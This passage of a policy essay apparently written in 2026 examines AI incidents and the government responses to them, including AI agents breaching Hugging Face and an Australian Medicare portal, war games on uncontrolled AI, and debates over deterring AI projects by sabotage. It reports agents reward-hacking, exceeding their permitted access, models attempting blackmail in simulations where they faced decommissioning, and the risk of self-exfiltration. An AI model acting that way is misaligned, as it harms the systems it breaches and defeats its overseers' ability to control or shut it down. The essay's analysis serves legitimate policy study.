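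The agents at Hugging Face could not do all of that, and they did respond to consequences and persuasion. They warned newcomers against looking at material that might disqualify them. Agents with little left to lose agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts but might help the other agents. OpenAI reports that one agent paused because its instructions did not cover harming real systems, and that another then posted "GO" and gave it six minutes. So such systems can be influenced, but these agents were weighing test scores, which a foreign ministry cannot threaten.

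A developer has more options. OpenAI says its agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and kept trying riskier methods. It describes the lack of a safe way to quit as one of the causes. A developer could offer a modest bargain by giving an agent credit for reporting that a task can't be done, which might have prevented much of the trouble in July.

Threats could also make matters worse. CNAS describes simulations that Anthropic ran in 2025, in which a model learned that a company was about to decommission it and also found evidence of an executive's affair. Leading models regularly tried blackmail. The set-up was contrived, and nobody offered to keep the model running if it behaved, so the simulations did not really test deterrence. Still, they are a reason to be careful about threatening to switch a system off, the threat that comes most naturally to officials.

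Governments can still deter the people who build and use AI systems if they can find them. Generous and colleagues point out that an aggressor who does not expect to get caught has little reason to hold back, and that AI may make cyberattacks and biological attacks harder to trace. After 2026, it would no longer sound absurd for a government that had hacked a rival to claim that an AI agent did it by mistake.

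The Los Alamos paper recommends alternatives to deterrence: studying dangerous systems on isolated computers, preparing specialist teams in advance and keeping detection methods secret. It argues that because models learn from public text, publishing those methods is like giving an enemy one's war plans. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew almost the opposite lesson from the attack on his company. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), he said that no company working in secret would solve AI safety, and called for giving every defender access to AI. Both have a point. A government could keep the details of its detection methods secret while publishing the incidents they detect, as banks do with fraud. But if it also hid the incidents, outsiders could not tell whether the methods worked.

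### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, has tested how officials might respond to an AI system that nobody controls. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which began in spring 2025. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts, played the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis.

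In the first turn, an enormous cyberattack had hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible, and the players soon found that the best responses to the different suspects conflicted, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. If China had launched the attack, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If an AI system had acted alone, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks.

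The second turn was set a week later. Players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. Nobody knew the agents' goals, and the agents did not communicate. All four groups wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. The groups asked for psychological analysis of the agents, hoping to communicate with them. They also wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis, and ways to deter other governments from taking advantage of the chaos.

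Many of the gaps they found were practical:

- The government could not easily tell which machines were vulnerable, or shut down only those. Foreign companies had made many of the robots.
- Most of the people who understand AI models worked for private companies, and the owners of the networks held most of the information about what the agents were doing.
- There were no rules of engagement for an opponent of this kind.
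- One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the phone and internet systems that everybody would need to coordinate a response.
- Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on whether civilians should destroy suspect machines.

Players did identify some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of military communications and isolating data centres that might be infected.

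The exercise is useful evidence of what experienced people would ask for in such a crisis, but not of how likely the crisis is. RAND chose to emphasise loss of control, and wrote a second turn in which the agents had already spread almost everywhere. It also told the players for certain who had attacked, which removed their hardest problem.

In 2026, confirmation of who was responsible came from the developer. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, heard from OpenAI 83 days after the breach. A developer with more to hide might have kept quiet. If someone had run an open-weight model on rented servers, there might have been no developer with records to search.

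### Accident, crime, product fault or attack?

RAND's players wanted a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack. Even full knowledge of the facts did not settle what to call the incidents of 2026.

| Label | What it assumes | Who takes charge | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Nobody meant to cause harm | Safety investigators | Agents took many deliberate steps, some of which they had recognised as out of bounds |
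| Crime | A person or company is at fault and knew or should have known | Police and prosecutors | A court cannot punish a model, and perhaps no human intended the break-in |
| Product fault | The developer could have prevented it | Regulators and civil courts | Lawsuits take years, and the system may still be running |
| Attack | An adversary has a purpose | Intelligence agencies and armed forces | Officials may retaliate against somebody who did not order it |

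OpenAI called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July and a "warning shot" in late August. The second phrase is odd for a company to use about its own software, because armed opponents fire warning shots on purpose. According to CyberScoop (2026), OpenAI described the event more plainly in its technical report, as a failure of alignment as much as of security.

Australian officials first treated the Medicare breach as a routine matter for technical staff. OpenAI had sent its notice of a "security vulnerability" to an address for public tip-offs, where staff found it the next day. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Albanese then used the language of hacking, saying that an agent had "infiltrated" a government website and gained unauthorised access. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber defence agency,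 helped with the forensic investigation. The government has set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for developers in 2027.

California described the Hugging Face attack as a product fault when it sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safety measures, the Los Angeles Times reported. Britain's AI Security Institute investigated its own incident as a failure of alignment, and Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as one might say of a bad employee's conduct.

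"Accident" may be a better description than it sounds. Normal accident theory, which the Federation of American Scientists discusses, holds that accidents are to be expected in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and too quickly for anyone to step in. Several small failures combine, none of which would have been serious alone. At OpenAI the failures included unsolvable tasks, agents with a lot of time to think, a shared software service that connected the agents, and early warnings whose significance the company did not yet understand.

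According to a rival theory, based on studies of aircraft carriers and air traffic control, organisations can run dangerous systems safely if the people closest to a problem are able and willing to stop work. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents using an earlier message board. Axios reports that the staff on call decided not to stop the test. Stopping it might have prevented the July attack, which makes the accident look much less inevitable.

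### Does "rogue AI" hide the developer?

Those misjudged warnings are the basis of the main objection to treating AI systems as hostile actors. If the AI is blamed, its developer begins to look like another victim. An expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction*, a collection of comments on the Hugging Face case, said that "rogue AI" was the headline but the real story was economics, geopolitics and governance. The expert added that a system with different tools, access, time or guardrails may behave very differently, and the developer chooses those.

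OpenAI's own account supports much of this. The company had reduced the models' guardrails, and training had rewarded some of the elaborate cheating that later got out of control. An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who responded to the July problems did not know what that meant. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the company's monitoring inadequate and reports that OpenAI did not learn of its agents' breach of Hugging Face until a week afterwards. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August but did not tell Australia for another four weeks. OpenAI is right that no human directed the attack on Hugging Face, but people still hold a factory's owner responsible for a chemical leak that nobody directed.

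To its credit, the company published a detailed and embarrassing report and gave outsiders more than a thousand transcripts. Delangue praised its cooperation. METR has called for companies to log such incidents and have the worst ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. A law might be needed, because METR admits it was aware while writing its report that it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. Air accident investigators seldom have this worry, because an airline cannot refuse them.

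Defenders of the security framing reply that liability does not stop a system that is still running. Suppose an AI system had copied itself to computers outside its developer's control. CNAS calls this self-exfiltration and warns that operators would lose most of their usual means of changing the model or shutting it down. Officials would have to find the copies, warn hospitals and power companies, and cut off servers, perhaps within hours. Whether or not the developer had been careless, they would need to study the system's behaviour and guess its next move, much as they would with an enemy.

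This reply is strong and compatible with the objection. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US Coast Guard directed the emergency response while BP, which was responsible for the well, paid for much of it. Neither had to treat the oil as a hostile actor. A government could handle a runaway AI system the same way, by taking charge quickly and billing the developer.

However, the reply applies only when nobody can stop the system. At Hugging Face, OpenAI could end the activity once it understood what was happening, so it needed better monitoring and somebody willing to shut the system down. The Medicare agent had stopped running long before anyone in Canberra heard of it. Evidence that a system has strange or harmful aims is a good reason to investigate its developer, but the case for emergency powers depends more on whether the developer has lost the ability to switch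 the system off, which had not happened in these incidents.

### What one state owes another

Albanese raised the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations. He also complained directly to Sam Altman that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government. A further question is whether the United States also had an obligation to Australia.

The United States probably did not owe much for the breach itself. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 rules, a state is responsible for the acts of its own organs and of people who act on its instructions or under its control. OpenAI is a private company, and there is no sign that the US government told it to look into Australian health spending. The British incident would be harder to defend because the AI Security Institute is part of the British government. If its test had damaged a foreign project, Britain could have been directly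 responsible.

States also have a duty not to let others use their territory to cause harm. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, killing more than 40 sailors. Three years later the International Court of Justice held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. Governments have since accepted a similar voluntary norm for computer networks. But the principle covers only harm that a state knowingly allows, and American officials could hardly have known about the Medicare breach in June, because OpenAI had not recorded it until August. Whose territory is involved may also be unclear, because a company in California can run an agent in a data centre in another country.

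An older case would help Australia more. In 1941 arbitrators held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter that had damaged land in Washington State. But they required serious harm and clear evidence, and the loss of some files from a statistics portal might not qualify.

Governments could adopt a stricter rule for AI, as they did for space. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars. Such a rule would give governments a strong reason to supervise their AI companies. But launches were few, easy to see and mostly done by governments, whereas AI companies run enormous numbers of agents. The United States would have the most to lose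 by agreeing, because it has so many of the leading developers.

A duty to warn would be easier to accept. After the Soviet Union was slow to admit the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments agreed within months on a convention requiring prompt notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. The channel for AI incidents that Washington announced with Beijing in September 2026 could do the same for those two countries, but it would not have helped Australia. To give prompt warnings, a government would also first have to make its own developers report incidents quickly.

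Open-weight models would make even this arrangement hard to apply. An agent built on one might run on rented machines in a dozen countries, with no developer monitoring it. Each country could fairly say it didn't know about the agent until someone told it which machines to switch off.

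## Would the framing justify threats or attacks on AI projects?

A government may refuse to switch off a dangerous AI system on its territory, or may be running the system itself. Other governments then have to decide whether to stop it themselves. They already have a policy for doing this with weapons of mass destruction, called counterproliferation. In 1993 the Pentagon began preparing American forces to deal with weapons that diplomacy had failed to stop. President Bush's *National Security Strategy* of 2002 went further and promised action against emerging threats "before they are fully formed".

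Calling something proliferation can easily lead officials to consider force. Once they say that certain actors must never have a capability, they need to decide what to do if export controls and inspections fail. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an international moratorium on frontier AI development whose members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes. "Rogue" here describes a data centre in a country that defies the moratorium, whether or not the AI inside is under control.

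Calling powerful AI a proliferation or rogue-actor threat does not create a legal right to attack AI projects. The UN Charter allows force in self-defence against an armed attack, and many governments extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is neither. An attacker also could not claim that the target had broken a promise, because no government has promised not to build a very powerful AI. Iraq and Iran, by contrast, had promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons.

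### What attacks on weapons programmes achieved

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it had started operating. The UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned the raid. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower technical path but also prompted it to start a covert weapons programme. Inspectors uncovered that programme after the 1991 Gulf War.

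In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely because they believed it still had weapons of mass destruction. American investigators later found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 people. Foreign intelligence agencies had missed Iraq's large nuclear programme in the 1980s, then wrongly believed it had one in 2003.

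Sabotage has been less bloody. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin until they broke in about 2009 and 2010. MIRI estimates that the worm damaged about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the broken ones and kept enriching uranium.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and scientists for twelve days, and American bombers hit the plants at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The bombing did serious damage, but international inspectors then lost track of roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026, but had not succeeded by the time Perry World House reviewed nuclear risks later that year.

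The strongest precedent for an attack is probably Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007, which Syria is not known to have replaced. Syria had few other nuclear facilities and was soon fighting a civil war. An AI project would be more like Iran's nuclear programme, because the knowledge is widespread and much of the equipment is replaceable. Bombing a data centre would destroy expensive chips, but the developer may have copies of the model elsewhere, and its researchers would still know how they trained it.

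### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the most developed proposal for deterrence by sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). MAIM is the part of their strategy that deals with great powers, while guarding chips and model weights is the nonproliferation part. They say they do not advocate attacks. In their view, states are already able and inclined to sabotage a rival's AI, and the task is to turn that into stable deterrence.

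The argument starts from the premise that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others. It could invent weapons faster than others could counter them, and might find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would also be in danger. Promises would not help much, since Russia, for example, would probably not trust an American assurance that the system was only for peaceful use. Threatened states would therefore act to stop the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would have little reason to start.

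The most likely route to such dominance, in their account, is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research without human help and each generation builds a better one. A lead of a few months might then grow into an enormous gap. This answers the common objection that China is too close behind the United States for either country to get far ahead.

States would respond on a ladder of increasing severity:

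1. **Espionage.** Spies and hackers find out what the rival is building.
2. **Covert sabotage.** They quietly spoil training runs or damage equipment.
3. **Open cyberattack.** The attacking state disables data centres or their power supply and no longer hides its purpose.
4. **Physical attack.** Missiles, drones or saboteurs destroy the facilities.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

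Each step gives the rival a chance to stop before the next. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds grim possibilities for the upper steps, including frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers and high-altitude nuclear explosions to burn out electronics across the United States.

### What would keep it stable

MAIM depends on each side seeing what the other is doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a mathematical model of competing AI companies that try to keep to a safer pace but can observe a rival's new capabilities only after a delay. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a company can build by cheating, and the more tempting cheating becomes. The same reasoning applies to states, and leading laboratories do keep some of their best models private.

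The projects must also stay vulnerable, which would make governments uncomfortable. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and want states to avoid fortifying them in ways a rival would see as a drastic escalation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but poor enough to let in a rival's spies. That would be hard to engineer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left.

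Both sides need to know which activities would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that fully autonomous AI research, with thousands of AI systems designing their successors, would be such an activity.

Finally, a government that halts a project must believe that its rival will respond by stopping the sabotage and will not secretly race ahead. The leading government has an even harder task, since it must convince others that it would not abuse a decisive advantage if it gained one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this as a game in which one state signals its restraint and the other decides whether to attack before the first becomes too strong. The signal is hard to trust because the state sends it before it has the power it promises not to abuse. Delaney suggests that the United States might write into its AI systems' rules that they must not help overthrow foreign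 governments, but doubts that it would accept such a tight constraint.

### Prevention instead of retaliation

The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the two ideas work quite differently. MAD was the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a rival must not do | Use its nuclear weapons | Come close to AI dominance |
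| The threat | Devastating retaliation afterwards | Sabotage beforehand |
| What must survive | Enough weapons to strike back | The means to reach the rival's data centres |
| How each side knows | Satellites and radar detect missile launches | Analysts judge a gradual and partly secret process |
| If deterrence fails | Both countries suffer catastrophe | The project loses time, and the conflict may spread |

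Under MAD, each side threatens to retaliate only if the other uses its weapons, so each can let the other keep them, whereas under MAIM the capability itself is intolerable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and compare MAIM to America's efforts to prevent Iran from developing nuclear weapons, a comparison that has since become less encouraging.

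*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows with a little algebra why the fear of disaster steadied the nuclear standoff but may not steady an AI race. Suppose a nuclear first strike succeeds with probability π and wins a prize worth V. If it fails, retaliation causes damage D. The strike costs I in either case, while a country that waits survives and gains nothing. Striking is then worthwhile only if:

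πV − (1 − π)D − I > 0, or equivalently V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With a 10 per cent chance of success, a cost of 1 and damage of 100, the prize must be worth more than 910. If the damage is 1,000, the prize must be worth more than 9,010, so the reason to wait is stronger when the war would be worse.

In the paper's model of the AI race, waiting does not protect a country from disaster, because its rival may build the dangerous system anyway. The damage D is therefore the same whether a country races or waits, so even the prospect of extinction gives neither country a reason to hold back alone. MAIM is an attempt to restore a penalty for racing, but the penalty is sabotage of a project rather than nuclear retaliation against a country.

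### Would the threat deter anyone?

Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND noticed a further problem with that penalty in 2025. A country loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well continue.

This is a serious objection, but its strength depends on where the red line is. A state that gives up only fully autonomous AI research can keep its commercial models, its chips and most of its military AI, and a physical attack would put all of those at risk. With a lower red line, the state would give up more by obeying and have less left for an attack to threaten. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even if a rival continued despite the threat. They argue that the rival would have to spend money on protection, might choose less dangerous research methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing inspection.

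MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay an AI project. Developers watch training runs closely, so they might notice interference early and restart from a saved copy. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept making progress. A state might have to threaten targets other than AI projects to frighten a determined rival, which would greatly increase the risk of general war.

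Mazarr, one of Rehman's co-authors, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the country making the threats could itself be deterred. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Chinese leaders might reasonably prefer the risk of American AI dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

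Hendrycks and Khoja answer that present-day AI is fragile. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Their case is the stronger one on near-term capability, since a government probably could badly damage a rival's AI projects today. Whether it would dare to is less certain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) counts war among the three great dangers of an AI race, partly because AI is so hard to measure that both sides might expect to win.

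The case for threats or attacks depends heavily on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, argues that AI can combine data from satellites, drones and hacked phones to track submarines, mobile missiles and other targets that survive by moving. James Fearon, one of the experts in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), is less worried. As Rendall and colleagues relate his argument, even a superintelligence would struggle against a nuclear power's countermeasures. If Fearon is right, a state that falls behind in AI keeps its nuclear deterrent and has much less reason to attack. But leaders would act on what they believed at the time, and frightened leaders might attack before they knew whether their deterrent would hold.

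### Where is the red line?

Wildeford and Delaney compare the problem to slicing a salami, because a country can let its AI do slightly more of the research each month without any single increase looking worth a war. MIRI adds that any general improvement in programming ability also helps with AI research, so a state can approach the line without intending to. By September 2026, China's cybersecurity standards committee had written that AI had begun to improve itself, although people still directed the work. An official in either capital would struggle to say how much more would cross the line.

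This problem would be worse if recursion took only days or weeks, because a rival might notice too late. But Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. American generals have never specified which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the limit. Governments could start with vague warnings and clarify them in talks. If all else failed, they could use a small act of sabotage to show the rival that it had gone too far.

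The idea of sabotage as a message conflicts with another of their replies. When Wildeford and Delaney objected that a victim might not know who had sabotaged it, Hendrycks and Khoja answered that MAIM does not need attribution, because a project that expects sabotage has reason to hold back no matter who the saboteur is. That works for simple disruption, but sabotage can't serve as a message unless the victim knows who sent it and can distinguish it from a software fault or a criminal's work.

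MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Outsiders could monitor that far more easily than the degree of autonomy in somebody's research. A major drawback is that the line would also block a good deal of useful and harmless AI.

### Hidden projects and false alarms

Critics focus mainly on how hard AI projects are to observe. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) says that satellites can find chips and data centres but not a better algorithm. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them. At least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier models at the time, some at several sites, which is a lot for a foreign intelligence service to follow. Wildeford and Delaney think developers might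 also spread training across many places or move it underground. Spying to monitor a project also looks the same as spying to steal it.

AI Frontiers gives a hypothetical example in which China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud service. American analysts might mistake this for an attempt to rush to superintelligence and recommend sabotage. The opposite mistake would be to overlook a new model design that soon gave China a decisive lead.

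Even with good intelligence, a government could often pick the wrong target, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose it suspects 1,000 foreign computing sites, of which 5 per cent, or 50, run a dangerous project. Its intelligence services detect 80 per cent of those, or 40, but also wrongly flag 10 per cent of the 950 harmless sites, or 95. Only 40 of the 135 flagged sites, about 30 per cent, are dangerous, so an attack on any one flagged site would probably hit a harmless one.

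| Quality of the evidence | Dangerous sites flagged | Harmless sites flagged | Flagged sites that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Detects 90% of dangerous sites | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Wrongly flags only 2% of harmless sites | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| Both improvements | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| Starting case, then inspectors visit every flagged site | 36 | 5 | 88% |

The last row assumes that inspectors recognise 36 of the 40 dangerous sites and wrongly confirm 5 of the 95 harmless ones. Clearing harmless sites raises the odds that a flagged site is dangerous far more than finding additional dangerous sites does, which favours on-site inspections over another satellite. But inspections cannot help with the 10 dangerous sites that nobody flagged, and in this case the inspectors also wrongly clear 4 of the dangerous sites they visit. If 1 per cent of projects were dangerous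 instead of 5, only about 7 per cent of the sites flagged in the starting case would be dangerous.

Real analysts would know much more about a handful of giant data centres than this example assumes. But the calculation also treats the judgements about each site as independent, and intelligence agencies can make the same mistake about all of them, as they did about Iraq's supposed weapons programmes in 2003.

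Inspection would therefore help MAIM a great deal, but MIRI points out a circularity in how Hendrycks and colleagues hope to obtain it. They expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspectors. But the threat is convincing only if a state can tell when a rival has crossed the line, and for that it needs the inspectors. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something easier to see, such as all of a rival's large data centres, but MIRI considers this close to blackmail.

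### Pressure to strike early

A government that thinks its rival is close to superintelligence can attack at once or wait for better evidence, but waiting could be fatal if the fear is justified. The rival knows this, so it expects an attack and has its own reason to strike first. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each side's suspicion feeds the other's. Mazarr worries about a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" and notes that a state could defeat the scheme by reaching superintelligence before anybody attacked.

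Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the AI race. They argue that states would fear surprise and misread each other even if nobody had written about MAIM, and might go straight to war if they had no smaller steps to take first. They are right that the danger predates MAIM. But their remedy makes attack an expected response to certain kinds of AI research, which makes every misreading more dangerous. Having smaller steps available helps only if the frightened state believes it has time to try them one by one.

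Delaney has estimated the probability of each step in the MAIM argument, taking the United States as the leader. Delaney gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a near-total loss of power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and then a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down. The chance that all three happen is therefore about 25 per cent. By the same estimates, there is a 42 per cent chance that China causes the delay, which leaves a 17 per cent chance that it attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that someone can take MAIM seriously and still expect it to fail, possibly in a war.

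Other strategists would rather make sabotage pointless. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and that the United States hide, disperse and protect its own. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise call for a more resilient American AI industry and better defences against AI-enabled weapons, without restricting progress. Both plans draw on the Cold War lesson that a country feels less need to shoot first when its forces can survive an attack. They assume that superintelligence will arrive gradually or that a country could endure a rival's lead. They also do little to stop a reckless developer from losing control of its system, which MAIM is at least meant to prevent.

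A government cannot easily follow both approaches. Under MAIM, data centres should stay exposed and burying them is evidence of hostile intent, whereas Mazarr's plan recommends burying them as a sensible precaution. If Washington buried its data centres on Mazarr's advice while Beijing was thinking in terms of MAIM, a measure intended to calm the rivalry could provoke the first attack.

### What governments have said

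No government has publicly adopted MAIM. The American order and memorandum of June 2026 focus on defence and procurement, while China's action plan and safety framework focus on testing and cooperation. Mazarr finds that neither side seems to think in MAIM's terms so far. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, while most Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

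Officials could stretch some older doctrines to cover AI. Since 2018 the Pentagon's cyber strategy has called for "defending forward", or disrupting malicious cyber activity at its source, including on foreign networks. That policy applies to people who are attacking or preparing to attack American systems. A foreign laboratory that trains a powerful model is doing neither, though an official who regarded the model as a weapon might see little difference between training it and preparing an attack.

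Governments may also have secret plans. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, and neither the United States nor Israel announced Stuxnet beforehand. The lack of a published doctrine is therefore little evidence of whether states could sabotage AI projects or have begun to. It is better evidence that MAIM does not yet exist as a system of deterrence, because a threat cannot influence what a rival builds if the rival has never heard it.

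## Can rivals cooperate against a shared AI threat?

A government that fears a rival's AI can threaten to sabotage it, or it can negotiate. In 2026 the United States and China chose to talk, and their presidents met three times between May and November. How much such talks can achieve depends on the danger being discussed, because the two countries' interests coincide on some AI dangers and conflict on others.

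### Where interests coincide

Rivals find it easiest to agree about terrorists, but they have also cooperated to keep weapons from other states. In the 1960s, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union gained much when another country acquired nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders worried most about West Germany, which was to take part in a proposed NATO fleet of nuclear-armed ships with multinational crews. The Johnson administration let the plan lapse, and in August 1967 the two superpowers submitted identical drafts of what became the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They did this while the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam against American forces.

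The common interest had limits even then. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping China's bomb programme. Khrushchev would not help, although he was already on bad terms with Beijing. China tested a bomb fifteen months later.

Neither Washington nor Beijing gains if a gang shuts down a hospital or an amateur grows a dangerous virus. The natural bargain is for each government to keep its own country's most dangerous models away from such people. But Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, while the leading American companies mostly sell remote access to theirs. A promise to keep dangerous weights private would therefore change Chinese practice much more than American practice. Beijing would probably want something in return, most obviously chips, which Washington does not want to give.

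Washington also fears a stronger China, and the two governments have no common interest on this issue. American officials think it dangerous for Chinese laboratories to get advanced chips, while Chinese officials think it dangerous to be cut off from them. At most, the two could limit both sides' AI, as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in 1972. By then the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, so neither side was giving up a large lead.

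An AI system outside anyone's control would threaten both the United States and China. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar shared danger from nuclear accidents, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and lead to war. Warnings under a similar agreement on AI would be harder to believe. If Washington told Beijing that an American company's AI agent had broken into a Chinese power grid by mistake, Beijing would have to consider that American hackers could have done it on purpose and blamed the agent. Washington would have the same doubt about such a warning from Beijing.

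A warning is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything and includes records the victim can compare with its own. It is also more convincing if it puts the sender at a disadvantage, for example by admitting a fault. But those records may reveal how the sender's best models work, and a company may be slow to tell any government what happened, as the Medicare breach showed.

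### From Beijing to Shenzhen

President Trump visited Beijing in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). "Guardrails" in these talks means political limits on AI, not the measures built into a model. Bessent also said it was of the utmost importance that the United States stay ahead, and that its lead was why Beijing wanted to talk.

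The Chinese version was more general. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, describes "constructive exchanges" and an agreement to launch a dialogue between the two governments. By September the meeting had produced few visible results. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two sides had signed nothing on AI in May, and that the chips Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not shipping.

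Before the next round of talks, Bessent told Axios that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, including those of open and closed models. The Trump administration had flatly rejected calls from the AI industry to slow down (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). China's Foreign Ministry also rejected those calls that week and warned against "fear-mongering".

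On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes Bessent as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers. China's state news agency reported only that the men had discussed issues "relating to AI".

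Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of these talks. This was probably sensible, since an argument about chips could have used up the whole weekend. But it also excluded the American AI policy that affects China most, and the one concession that might have persuaded Beijing to restrict open weights.

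President Xi arrived in Washington three days later. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that he urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. They argued that the two governments needed to establish regular talks before something went wrong. Late that night, the White House announced an AI agreement.

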